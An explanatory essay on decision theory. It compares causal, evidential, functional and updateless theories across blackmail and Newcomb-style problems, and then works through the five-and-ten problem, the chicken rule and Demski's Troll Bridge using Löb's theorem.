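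FDT agents also treat observations differently from CDT agents. A CDT agent who finds the blackmailer's program running rules out every possibility in which it isn't. An FDT agent uses the observation only to identify the input to her decision function. When she imagines refusing, she imagines a world in which the blackmailer foresaw the refusal and probably never started the program.

This doesn't mean that she always refuses. Suppose the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of those who would refuse. Refusing then costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so she refuses, even while the program is running. Above an error rate of 0.1%, she pays. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011% as a rate at which she would pay, but their own figures suggest that they meant 0.11%.)

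Wei Dai proposed a closely related theory, updateless decision theory (UDT), in 2009. It judges each choice by the agent's prior, meaning the beliefs she held before she observed anything. Demski and colleagues distinguish two versions, where o is now an observation and E is the average according to the prior:

UDT 1.0: on observing o, take the action a with the highest E(U | my policy answers o with a)

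UDT 1.1: adopt the policy π with the highest E(U | my policy is π)

Dai introduced UDT 1.1 because an agent who chooses one response at a time can fail to coordinate with herself. Suppose she must press a red or a green button twice. Her memory of the first press is erased before the second, but each time she is told which press it is. She gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing if the colors differ. A UDT 1.0 agent who expects her other press to be red will press red, whereas a UDT 1.1 agent compares complete plans and presses green twice. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer a version of FDT that chooses whole policies, though they think this matters only in problems with several agents.

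| | EDT | CDT | FDT and UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR Blackmail | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
| Mechanical Blackmail | Pay | Pay | Refuse |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

Choosing whole policies isn't enough by itself. Soares and Fallenstein consider a version of CDT that does so, and find that it still fails in a problem they call Retro Blackmail. A blackmailer predicts how an AI system will respond to a threat by using a stolen copy of its original source code. Before the blackmailer decides whether to make the threat, the system could reprogram itself to refuse. But a CDT system regards the stolen copy as causally separate from itself, so it concludes that reprogramming itself wouldn't prevent the threat and would only stop it from giving in when that is cheaper. If the threatened damage is $150 million and the demand is $100 million, it might pay as much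 as $49 million to avoid the change. An agent that treats the copy's decision as linked to its own will accept the change, and the blackmailer will foresee this and not make the threat.

### The charge that the agent knowingly takes a loss

Many philosophers think this gets the victim's situation wrong. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz (2018) imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible, and the victim is certain that nothing similar will happen again, so refusing has no value as a signal. Under FDT, the victim refuses because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane because the victim is already being blackmailed and can't change that.

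If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, refusing a $1 demand is the better policy only if the blackmailer wrongly threatens fewer than one in a million of those who would refuse. FDT agents would pay a less accurate blackmailer, which narrows this objection somewhat. But Schwarz can stipulate the accuracy he needs, and then the victim does accept ruin to save a dollar.

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) gives a starker case, called Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will kill you if you take it, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb in the left box only if she expected you to take the right one. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note saying that she expected you to take the right box. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody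 will learn from your choice. MacAskill says that an FDT agent takes the left box and burns to death. This violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which you should choose the action with the best outcome when you know for certain what each action will bring.

Demski replies in a comment under MacAskill's essay that a decision problem should include an account of how agents get into it, and that we should judge a policy by its results across that whole process. Agents disposed to take the left box almost never see a bomb and almost always save $100, so taking the left box is the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing about 10²⁶ dollars. Another commenter points out that the verdict also depends on what the simulated person saw. If the simulation saw an empty left box, anyone who sees a bomb there knows that the predictor made a mistake and can take the right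 box without affecting her prediction, as UDT agents would.

Soares and Fallenstein suggest making the refusal less strange by having the agent act as if she can't tell whether she is really facing the threat or is only a figure in the blackmailer's prediction. Schwarz responds to a similar suggestion by saying he is sure he is real and nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. His response is hard to dispute when the predictor works from notes or statistics. It is less clearly right if the predictor runs a conscious simulation of the agent, but then even a CDT agent has a reason to take the simulated copy into account.

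A better argument for choosing policies is that most people already accept the reasoning in the philosopher Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem. A driver who is 99% accurate at detecting lies will rescue you from the desert only if she believes you will pay her $1,000 once you reach the city, where she can't make you pay. CDT and EDT agents wouldn't pay, so she leaves them to die. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, in which the agent can see the million. Leaving the extra $1,000 is the same choice as paying the driver, yet many people would pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that gratitude explains the difference. But that explanation could equally count against their view, because someone may think the hitchhiker owes the driver money without thinking that paying is in the hitchhiker's interest.

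Critics can also get much of the practical benefit without giving up CDT. Schwarz would build a CDT agent with enough pride to prefer mutual ruin to giving in, which makes it a poor target for blackmail. MacAskill would apply CDT's standards separately to dispositions and acts, so it can be right to become someone who refuses blackmail even though each refusal is a wrong act. Neither proposal gives an agent a reason to pay in counterfactual mugging, and Schwarz thinks that Newcomb-like problems with predictors hardly ever arise in a world like ours. MacAskill's proposal also means that an agent with the best disposition will sometimes act irrationally by the standards of her own theory, a result that MacAskill accepts but Yudkowsky and Soares want to avoid.

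### Which agents do better

Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT mainly by saying that its followers get more of what they want. Schwarz answers that this depends on which cases we count. Among people already facing a blackmailer, those who pay do better. FDT agents do better only if we also count the cases where they avoid being blackmailed, and even then an environment could single them out for punishment. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such environments as unfair, and claim success only where the outcome depends on what the agent does, not how she reasons. They admit that they can't define fairness precisely. For example, if a game punishes anyone whose action matches that of a copy of a particular FDT agent, that agent always loses, even though the rules formally refer only to actions.

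Schwarz also offers a case without a hostile predictor. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather live miserably than not exist. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended childlessness, his father would probably have had no children, and the man would not exist. FDT therefore tells the man to have children, which makes him miserable. A CDT agent in his position would remain childless and have a better life. One commenter objects that the case is impossible, since every earlier ancestor must have faced the same choice. Schwarz replies that the father's choice need only be likely to match the son's. The case is awkward for FDT because the man already exists and nobody is trying to influence him.

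MacAskill raises a different worry about judging choices by the prior. Suppose you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but then tasted both and learned that you prefer hummus. Avocado still looks better according to your prior. Demski answers that the policy with the highest value according to the prior is to take whichever sandwich you turn out to prefer. A UDT agent therefore uses evidence in the normal way unless someone's response to its policy gives it a reason not to.

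Demski and colleagues make this more precise with a version of counterfactual mugging in which the coin has an unknown bias and the agent sees some practice tosses. If the predictor considers only what she would do after seeing those same tosses, she should use them to estimate the bias and pay if her estimated chance of tails is below 10/11. If he averages what she would do over all the tosses she might have seen, she should ignore the tosses and pay as though the coin were fair. So how much evidence she should ignore depends on how the predictor reasons, which she may not know.

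### If the algorithm had given a different answer

To apply FDT, an agent must work out what else would change if her decision function had a different output. But a mathematical function can't have a different output for the same input, so she has to reason from an impossible assumption. Levinstein and Soares concede that no full theory of such reasoning exists, and Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of one the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT.

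Schwarz argues that the usual way of reasoning from impossible assumptions would ruin FDT. Mathematicians who assume something false for the sake of a proof accept whatever follows from it, including contradictions. By that standard, if FDT favoured two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars and a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would be true if an unproved conjecture were false, and that an FDT agent needs to answer only narrow questions about how predictors would respond. But someone reasoning about an unproved conjecture doesn't yet know whether it is false, so the comparison gives little guidance to an agent who can work out her own choice and must then suppose that she chooses otherwise.

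Schwarz suggests that the agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of person who makes a certain choice, which doesn't require supposing anything impossible. This wouldn't give Yudkowsky and Soares everything they want, because a supposition about one person doesn't automatically extend to everyone who runs the same function.

It can also be unclear which things depend on the function. Soares and Fallenstein mention programs written in a different language, and an opponent who copies the agent's move 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. MacAskill gives the example of a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign only when ours doesn't. If a minus sign means "positive" in that country, the two calculators run the same algorithm, and otherwise they don't. MacAskill thinks no deeper fact settles this, so what FDT requires would depend on an arbitrary reading of the symbols.

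Most real predictors don't run anyone's algorithm. MacAskill imagines one who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. Levinstein and Soares consider a predictor who looks only at eye colour, and accept that an FDT agent should then take both boxes. That seems right, because such a predictor would make the same forecast whatever policy the agent adopted. Cases between eye colour and a full simulation are harder. MacAskill describes a series of mechanisms that gradually become more like a predictor, and objects that at some point a tiny physical change would reverse FDT's recommendation.

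Soares and Fallenstein also discuss a version of UDT that avoids having to identify copies of the agent. It searches for proofs in Peano Arithmetic (PA) about what outcome would follow from each policy. But if PA proves that a program will never choose some policy, PA also proves that choosing that policy would lead to the best possible outcome, because anything follows from a contradiction. The search can then return a bad policy as the best one.

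### Being exploited by whoever commits first

Refusing to pay protects an agent only from people who respond to what she would do. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the problem with a game by Vladimir Slepnev. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The agent can simulate the human perfectly, but the human can't simulate the agent. The human reasons that the agent will foresee whatever he writes and choose the best response, so he writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1.

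The agent still gains a dollar, so it isn't choosing to lose money. But the human, who is the worse predictor, gets nine dollars, and Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that greater predictive power could harm an agent. The agent might want a policy of punishing greedy players by making the total exceed 10. That would deter a human who could discover the policy, but this human has already chosen 9 without checking.

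A blackmailer can use the same advantage to cause a real loss. In Mechanical Blackmail, suppose she threatens everyone without predicting who will pay. An FDT agent's policy then has no effect on whether she threatens it, so paying $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. A blackmailer who can convincingly commit to ignoring predictions can therefore collect from an agent who would have refused one who relied on them. The agent could commit even earlier to refusing everybody, to try to discourage blackmailers from doing this. But if both sides make such commitments, the program runs and each loses $1,000,000. Choosing by policy doesn't determine who commits first, or what happens when both try.

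### When such agents would keep their own rule

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that following a good decision theory shouldn't lead an agent to abandon it. CDT fails this test because agents that follow it will pay beforehand to bind themselves to one-boxing. Demski and colleagues investigate when UDT passes. They say that a property of an agent "tiles" if the agent has no motive to change it over time, like a pattern of tiles that repeats across a floor. For AI safety, they want to know whether a system that could rewrite itself would preserve its safeguards.

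Their first theorem, which concerns UDT 1.1, assumes that a policy's value depends only on the agent's outward behaviour, not on whether she modifies herself to produce it. For every policy that involves self-modification, another then produces the same behaviour without it and has the same value. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify herself, though she may be indifferent. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent fixes every future response in one enormous calculation. Any realistic agent must trust a later self whose choices she can't yet predict, but this agent never has to.

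For UDT 1.0, which leaves later choices open, they first prove the same conclusion by adding an assumption that rules out coordination failures like the one with the buttons. They concede that this amounts to assuming the agent trusts her own choices. Another theorem gives her better grounds for that trust. She knows that her later choices will follow UDT 1.0, though not what they will be, and concludes that she would gain nothing by overriding them.

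This result requires other conditions to be stronger. Each self-modification may change only one response and can't trigger further modifications. The agent must also expect her responses to different observations to fit together well, and her estimate of the value of her best later choice must be at least as high as it would be if she already knew what that choice was. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. Their proofs also rely on self-referential probabilities, which raise difficulties they leave unresolved. They describe the results as mathematical sketches.

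None of the theorems shows that the agent's original beliefs are good enough to guide her forever. An agent with limited computing power starts before she has worked out what her beliefs imply, so her first opinions on mathematical questions can be almost arbitrary. If she does whatever she would have committed to at that point, she may keep following a plan that a little more thought would have shown to be bad. Demski and colleagues would like her to use the results of later calculations whenever that helps her, as she uses the practice tosses of the coin. They have conjectures about how to achieve this, but no proof.

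## The view that agents reason wrongly about actions they will not take: Troll Bridge

Every rule discussed so far, from CDT to UDT, must evaluate actions that the agent will reject. Eisenstat and Demski think that agents can make serious mistakes in this evaluation, whatever they believe about causes or policies. Their main example concerns proof-based agents, which rate each action by what they can prove would follow from taking it. Such agents are unrealistic, but one can write out every step of their reasoning.

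### Proofs about proofs

Most of these agents use Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. In 1931, Kurt Gödel showed how to code sentences and proofs as numbers, which lets PA express claims about what PA can prove. The same technique works for computer programs, so PA can also express claims such as "this program outputs 5" and "PA proves that this program outputs 5". An agent whose source code searches for PA proofs can use PA to reason about that search.

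Logicians count "if A, then B" as false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true whenever A is false. If PA proves that an agent won't take a $10 bill, it also proves "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" and "if the agent takes the $10, it gets a million dollars". Similarly, an inconsistent system, one that proves both a sentence and its negation, proves every sentence.

Almost all mathematicians believe that PA is consistent. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that PA can't prove its own consistency unless it is in fact inconsistent. Martin Löb extended this result in 1955. Here □S means "PA proves S", and the arrow means "if ... then":

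Löb's theorem: if PA proves □S → S, then PA proves S.

The condition is that PA proves "if S is provable, then S is true". By Löb's theorem, PA can prove this only about sentences that it can prove anyway, even though it sounds like something PA should be able to prove about every sentence. The entry *Löb's theorem* in nLab, an online mathematics reference, describes the theorem as a generalisation of Gödel's. To see why, let S be "0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is false, "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" amounts to "PA doesn't prove 0 = 1", which means that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if PA proved its own consistency, it would also prove 0 = 1.

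Löb's theorem also follows from Gödel's. Suppose PA proves □S → S, and add "S is false" to its axioms. The enlarged system proves that PA doesn't prove S. If PA doesn't prove S, then adding "S is false" to PA can't produce a contradiction, so the enlarged system proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it is therefore inconsistent. This means "S is false" contradicts PA's axioms, so PA proves S.

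The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), which announced Patrick LaVictoire's primer on Löb's theorem, explains why the theorem matters for agents. It illustrates the self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) uses the theorem to get programs that read each other's code to cooperate. Suppose each of two programs cooperates if it can prove that the other will. If "both cooperate" is provable, each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both do. By Löb's theorem, "both cooperate" is therefore provable, and the programs cooperate without either having to go first.

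### How an agent can talk itself into taking $5

The same reasoning can also produce a bad choice. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants as much money as possible.

Casper considers an agent that obeys any proof about what it will do. One such agent is a program that first looks for a proof that it takes the $5, takes the $5 if it finds one, and otherwise takes the $10. The code guarantees that if "the program takes the $5" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem it is provable, so the program takes the $5, whatever the bills are worth. Casper concludes that such proofs could make an obedient agent take any action, whether an adversary supplies the proof or the agent finds it. This conclusion needs some qualification, because if a single program met Löb's condition for both bills, PA would prove that it takes each of them. Which bill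 an obedient program takes depends on which proof it looks for first.

Having the agent compare payoffs seems safer. The agent in *Embedded Agency* searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". It takes the $5 if it finds one in which x is greater than y, and otherwise takes the $10. The environment pays the value of the chosen bill, so one would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the $10. But let S be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0".

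1. Suppose that S is provable.
2. Given enough time, the agent finds a proof of S, or of another sentence that favours the $5, and takes the $5.
3. The first half of S is then true, because the agent takes the $5 and gets $5.
4. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and anything follows from a false assumption.
5. So if S is provable, S is true.

PA can carry out all of this reasoning. By Löb's theorem, S is therefore provable, and an agent that searches long enough takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent rejects the $10 because it can prove that taking it would pay nothing, and this is provable only because the agent rejects it.

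More thinking doesn't correct the mistake, because the proof is valid and its conclusion is true in the logician's sense of "if". Experience may not correct it either, since an agent that never takes the $10 never sees what it would have received. Switching from proofs to conditional probabilities doesn't solve the problem, because if the agent is certain that it won't take the $10, P(outcome | take the $10) is zero divided by zero.

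Demski and Garrabrant admit that their example is slightly rigged, because the agent takes the $5 when it finds a proof and the $10 by default. For a more even-handed agent, the result depends on its search order. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) derives the bad choice, taking the $5, for an agent that looks for a payoff for each action and takes the action with the higher payoff. The derivation works only if the agent can prove that it would find "if I take the $10, I get $0" before any other payoff for the $10. If the derivation worked without that condition, the same method could also be used to prove that the agent takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent.

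### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov found a way to block these proofs, and Vladimir Slepnev published it in 2011 in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. Their agent has an imaginary device, the oracle, that tells it whether any given sentence has a proof. It then follows three steps:

1. If PA proves that the agent won't take some action, take that action at once.
2. Otherwise, find a provable payoff for each action.
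3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

The first step is the chicken rule, which Slepnev describes as playing chicken with the universe. The rule seems perverse, but an agent whose logic proves only true things never has to apply it. If PA proved that the agent wouldn't take the $10, the agent would take it, and PA would have proved something false.

This removes the spurious proof. PA can prove "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $10" from the environment's code alone. If PA also proved "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0", the two sentences would imply that the agent doesn't take the $10, since it can't get both amounts. The chicken rule would then make the agent take it, so PA would have proved something false. As long as PA proves only truths, then, $10 is the only provable payoff for taking the $10, and the agent takes it. Slepnev uses the same argument to show that the agent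 takes one box in Newcomb's problem and gets the million.

Benson-Tilsen shows that one simple class of agents needs the chicken rule or something equivalent. For each action, these agents go through a list of possible payoffs and record the first one they can prove. If PA can prove that the agent won't take an action, every payoff for that action is provable, so the agent records whichever comes first on the list. An agent that tries $0 first for the ten-dollar bill and $5 first for the five-dollar bill ends up with the $5. To be sure of choosing the best action whatever the payoffs are, the agent must start every list with the highest possible payoff. This has the same effect as the chicken rule, because the agent then records the highest payoff for any action it can prove it won't take.

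Benson-Tilsen still finds the rule unsatisfactory. It works by preventing the agent from knowing what it will do, and it isn't clear that an agent able to edit its own code would keep the rule. The rule is also hard to extend to agents that reason with probabilities.

### The bridge and the troll

Even with the chicken rule, researchers wanted a general way to tell spurious consequences of an action from real ones. Scott Garrabrant suggested comparing the lengths of proofs. In the five-and-ten problem, the environment's code is enough to prove that taking the $10 bill yields $10, while the proof that it yields nothing has to go through the agent's whole decision. Garrabrant therefore conjectured that if "this action leads to X" has a short proof, and "this action doesn't lead to X" has a much longer proof or none at all, then the action really would lead to X.

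Eisenstat refuted Garrabrant's conjecture in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. In the original counterexample, one action yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and the other always yields 5. The conjecture was already nicknamed the "trolljecture", and the counterexample later acquired a story about a troll. Demski's 2019 post *Troll Bridge* tells that story and gives the version that most people now discuss.

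An agent wants to cross a river. It can wade across, which is worth 0, or use a bridge with a troll underneath. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, which here means that the agent's logic is inconsistent.

| | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Cross the bridge | +10 | −10 |
| Don't cross | 0 | 0 |

The troll's condition is connected to the agent's reasons because an inconsistent PA would prove everything, including that crossing is worth +10, and an agent that relied on PA would then cross because of a worthless proof. If PA is consistent, as almost everyone believes, the bridge is safe.

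The simplest agent for this problem, modelled on the one in Eisenstat's post, crosses exactly when PA proves "if the agent crosses, it gets +10". Call that sentence Good, and let Bad be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The following argument uses only steps that PA can carry out itself:

1. Suppose that PA proves Bad.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. The agent's code lets it cross only if PA proves Good, so PA proves Good.
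4. PA now proves both that crossing yields −10 and that it yields +10. These can't both happen, so PA proves that the agent doesn't cross.
5. Whenever PA proves a sentence, it can also prove that it does so, by checking the proof. So PA proves that Good is provable. It can also read the agent's code, so it proves that the agent crosses.
6. PA proves both that the agent crosses and that it doesn't, so PA is inconsistent.
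7. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
8. Steps 2 to 7 show that, given step 1, if the agent crosses, it gets −10. In other words, Bad is true.
9. Steps 1 to 8 show that if Bad is provable, Bad is true.
10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves Bad.

The agent can now prove that the bridge would blow up if the agent crossed. If it crossed anyway, PA would have to prove Good as well, and steps 4 to 6 would make PA inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, the agent does not cross and gets 0, although the bridge would have held.

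Eisenstat's proof reaches the same result through Gödel's theorem. Suppose the agent crosses and the bridge holds. The bridge holds only if PA is consistent, and since the agent crossed, PA proves Good and therefore proves that the agent crosses. Because PA is consistent, it can't also prove Bad, so adding "the agent crosses and the bridge holds" to its axioms causes no contradiction. PA with that sentence added therefore proves its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem makes it inconsistent. PA therefore rules out a safe crossing.

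This is a counterexample to Garrabrant's conjecture. Bad has a proof and "if the agent crosses, it doesn't get −10" has none, so the conjecture implies that crossing would destroy the bridge and that PA would be inconsistent if the agent crossed. Eisenstat also describes a version in which the agent looks only at proofs up to some maximum length. Good then has a proof in PA, which simulates the agent and shows that it doesn't cross. But that proof must be longer than the maximum, or the agent would have found it and crossed. The proof of Bad is far shorter, because its length grows only with the logarithm of the maximum. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* gives a revised conjecture, but Eisenstat found a counterexample to that one too.

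### Why the order of the assumptions matters

In his post, Demski makes the first two assumptions in the opposite order. He supposes that the agent crosses, then that Bad is provable, and applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses. In a comment under the post, Stuart Armstrong questioned whether this is allowed.

In general, Löb's theorem can't be applied inside an assumption. It requires PA to prove □S → S outright, without relying on a further assumption A. Armstrong shows this by letting A be the sentence □S → S itself, which makes "if A, then □S → S" trivially true for any S. If Löb's theorem worked inside an assumption, PA could then prove "if A, then S". With "0 = 1" as S, this would mean "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", so PA would have proved its own inconsistency, which it doesn't do as long as everything it proves is true.

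The ten steps above avoid the problem because they apply Löb's theorem at step 10, when no assumptions remain. The published proof needs only this rearrangement. Its opening assumption that the agent crosses is unnecessary because Bad already begins with "if the agent crosses".

Armstrong also worried that the argument depended on small details of the agent. Demski's agent compares every payoff it can prove for each action, and it stays off the bridge by default. Armstrong noted that if the agent crossed by default instead, its crossing would no longer show that PA had proved anything good about the bridge. Demski replied that it would be worrying if an agent's good sense depended on its default action, and that the troll could also punish crossing by default, though he hadn't checked that version in detail. Armstrong then proposed an agent for which the default never matters, and agreed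 after some discussion that the proof still applies to it.

### What the agent gets wrong

Demski objects to the agent's certainty of disaster, not to its refusal to cross. The agent can prove neither that PA is consistent nor that it is inconsistent, so one would expect it to allow for both outcomes.

The proof of Bad also differs from the spurious proof about the $10. That proof relied on the agent's decision not to take the bill, so PA could disprove "the agent takes the $10". Here, PA can't prove that the agent won't cross. If it could, Good would follow, and the agent would cross. PA can't rule out crossing, but it can prove that if the agent crosses, PA is inconsistent. The agent therefore reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

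Eisenstat locates the error in the inference from crossing to the existence of a proof (step 3 above), which he calls "causally backwards". The agent's search for a proof causes its choice, but the argument infers the result of the search from the choice. An outsider can reason this way to explain a choice already made. Someone who knows the code and sees the agent walking onto the bridge should conclude that PA has proved something absurd, and should expect an explosion. An agent that is still deciding needs to know what crossing would cause. A CDT agent using Pearl's "do" would never reason backwards. It would treat the consistency of PA as fixed, like the contents of Newcomb's opaque box, and with these payoffs it would cross whenever it thought PA more than 50% likely to be consistent. But Pearl's method applies to causal networks, and Eisenstat points out that nobody has a good equivalent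 for logical links.

Demski objects that the reasoning is circular, and he illustrates this with chess. A player sees that she can put her queen in danger and force checkmate in four moves. She reasons that only poor players endanger their queens, and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so she decides against the move. She should have judged the move by what it leads to on the board before asking whether it was foolish.

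When a commenter challenged this comparison, Demski narrowed it. A player with independent reason to think she is playing badly today can sensibly avoid moves that require skill. But it makes no sense for her to avoid a move that looks bad only because she expects to blunder after it, if she expects to blunder only because the move looks bad. Demski granted that the proof-based agent might be closer to the sensible player, but he thinks the case against agents that weigh probabilities is much stronger.

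He was probably right to concede this. Another commenter gives a summary of the agent's reasoning that doesn't look circular. The agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is safe. It would then have proved that its own logic is consistent, which only an inconsistent logic can do, so the bridge would blow up. This summary can be made into a full proof that never assumes that Bad is provable. If the agent crosses, PA proves Good and also proves that the agent crosses, so it proves that the agent gets +10. The agent gets +10 only if PA is consistent, so PA has proved its own consistency and, by Gödel's theorem, is inconsistent. Eisenstat's objection still applies, because this version also starts by inferring from the act of crossing that a proof exists. The charge that the agent reasons backwards is therefore stronger than the charge that its reasoning is circular.

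### The comparison with the smoking lesion

A standard objection to EDT uses a simpler relative of Ahmed's insurance case. In this imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Someone who enjoys smoking has no reason to give it up, since abstaining won't remove the lesion. An EDT agent abstains anyway, because smoking would be evidence that she has it. *Troll Bridge* compares this case with the bridge:

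| | Smoking lesion | Troll Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden fault in the agent | A lesion | An inconsistency in its logic |
| Act that the fault leads to | Smoking | Crossing |
| Harm that the fault does | Cancer | The troll blows up the bridge |
| What the agent decides | Not to smoke | Not to cross |

Demski attributes the resemblance to how both agents evaluate an action. Each adds "I do this" to what it already believes and looks at what else must then be true or likely, treating an action it is considering as if it had observed that action.

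Demski has come to think of Troll Bridge as "the real smoking lesion", because he has never been satisfied with how the original is set up. He has often defended EDT against objections of this kind, but he says his defences don't work here. The usual appeal to cravings that the agent has already noticed doesn't help, because the agent at the bridge believes that crossing would reveal whether PA is consistent, and it can't tell this from its source code, even though it has all of it.

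The bridge agent looks worse than the EDT agent in the smoking story in one respect. In the smoking story, the lesion is real and many smokers have it, so the EDT agent's fear rests on a pattern among people. In Troll Bridge, nobody has found a contradiction in PA, and hardly anyone expects to. The link between crossing and disaster exists only in what PA can prove about this one agent.

### Keeping or dropping the chicken rule

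The simplest agent has no explicit chicken rule, but it behaves as if it did. If PA proved that the agent wouldn't cross, Good would follow, and the agent would cross. Demski's other examples also depend on some version of the rule.

The chicken rule is meant to let an agent reason sensibly about every action by ensuring that it can never rule one out in advance. This doesn't help in Troll Bridge, where an agent with an explicit chicken rule crosses only if PA has proved that it won't, or that crossing is worth more than staying. Either proof would make PA inconsistent, so the agent can only consider crossing in cases where its logic has failed, and those are the cases in which the troll punishes crossing.

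Benson-Tilsen's result doesn't contradict this, because it assumes that PA can prove the true payoff of whichever action the agent takes. Slepnev's agent likewise picks the best action only where PA can prove which action is best. In the five-and-ten problem, PA can prove this from the environment's code. In Troll Bridge, the true payoff of crossing depends on PA's consistency, which PA can't prove.

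Demski calls the situation a "catch-22". The chicken rule makes agents refuse to cross a sound bridge, but removing it leaves them open again to spurious proofs, which he considers much more common than problems like Troll Bridge. One response is to accept that agents will always be vulnerable to some problems of this kind. Another is to replace the rule with a full theory of what would happen if an agent took an action that its own logic may rule out, but variants of Troll Bridge already defeat some candidates. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski suggests letting the agent's expectations about crossing differ from its conditional probabilities in such cases, though he hadn't yet worked out a concrete way to do so.

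## The view that the environment is at fault

If every agent is vulnerable to some problem, then a failure may be due more to the problem than to the agent. Causal theorists made similar arguments long before Troll Bridge, in response to one-boxers who kept asking them why they weren't rich if they were so smart.

### Riches and opportunities

Two-boxers agree that one-boxers tend to end up richer, as Schwarz explains in *Why ain'cha rich?*, but they deny that one-boxers choose better. Lewis gave the classic version of this reply in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). He argued that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million to take by the time they chose, and that "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Lewis quotes the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper for the general moral that if someone predicts behaviour well and richly rewards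 predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich.

The philosopher James Joyce defended CDT in a similar way in 1999. A one-boxer usually chooses between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 and takes the smaller amount, while a two-boxer usually chooses between nothing and $1,000 and takes the larger. Oesterheld and Conitzer summarise Joyce as saying that CDT makes the best of the situation and EDT doesn't.

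Neal gives an example without a predictor. Embezzlers work in pairs, and each can gain $1,000 by cancelling a $1,000,000 payment to the other. Within a single population, those who cooperate by leaving their partner's payment alone end up $1,000 poorer on average than those who cancel it. If there are several groups, some more cooperative than others, and embezzlers always work with someone from their own group, cooperators may be richer on average because they tend to have cooperative partners. But nobody chooses her group, so Neal sees no reason to cooperate. He adds that the question about riches can also be a problem for FDT, because its followers will be poor too if FDT recommends taking both boxes when the predictor relies only on categories.

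*Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* challenges the reply about opportunities by comparing it with stories named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In these stories, someone stands ready to force an agent to act in a certain way, but never has to, because the agent does it anyway. Many philosophers say that such an agent had no opportunity to do otherwise. The paper argues that anyone who accepts this can't also excuse two-boxers by saying that they had no opportunity to get rich.

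In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow stages a debate in which a two-boxer objects to comparing people who had different opportunities. When the one-boxer asks her which comparison would be fair, she finds that the familiar versions of CDT don't give her a good answer, and she gives them up. She concludes that rational people are the ones who create the most wealth in the long run, though they may not have the most.

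*Richness and rationality* concludes that the question about riches doesn't resolve the debate over CDT. Lewis thought so too. He would have liked one-boxers to accept that a predictor could make the followers of any theory poor, including theirs, but he found that no predictor can openly reward the choice that EDT forbids. If she announces that she will leave the million only for people she expects to make that choice, making it can raise the probability of the million, and EDT stops forbidding it once the increase is large enough. With the usual prizes, EDT favours one box when taking it raises that probability by more than 0.001.

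- If EDT forbids taking one box, one-boxers almost certainly get the million and two-boxers don't, so EDT recommends taking one box.
- If EDT forbids taking both boxes, two-boxers almost certainly get the million, so EDT recommends taking both.
- If EDT ranks the choices equally, she never leaves a million, so the extra $1,000 makes taking both boxes better.

Each case in which EDT agents are supposed to know in advance that they will end up poor contradicts itself, because once people know that an act is rewarded, choosing it becomes good news and EDT favours it. CDT agents, by contrast, can know in advance that Newcomb's predictor will leave them poor. One-boxers can therefore go on treating riches as evidence of rationality, and Lewis called the result a standoff. His proof doesn't show that EDT agents are safe once they have made an observation. In XOR Blackmail, for example, they learn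 the rule from the letter and still pay.

The reply about opportunities works less well for the Adversarial Offer. A two-boxer who leaves with $1,000 had no better option, but a buyer who picks an empty box could have made $2 by taking the other one, or lost nothing by declining. A causal theorist can answer that the EDT agent also wasted an opportunity, because the seller usually foresees that the agent will decline and so fills both boxes. Unlike the buyer, though, the EDT agent doesn't lose any money.

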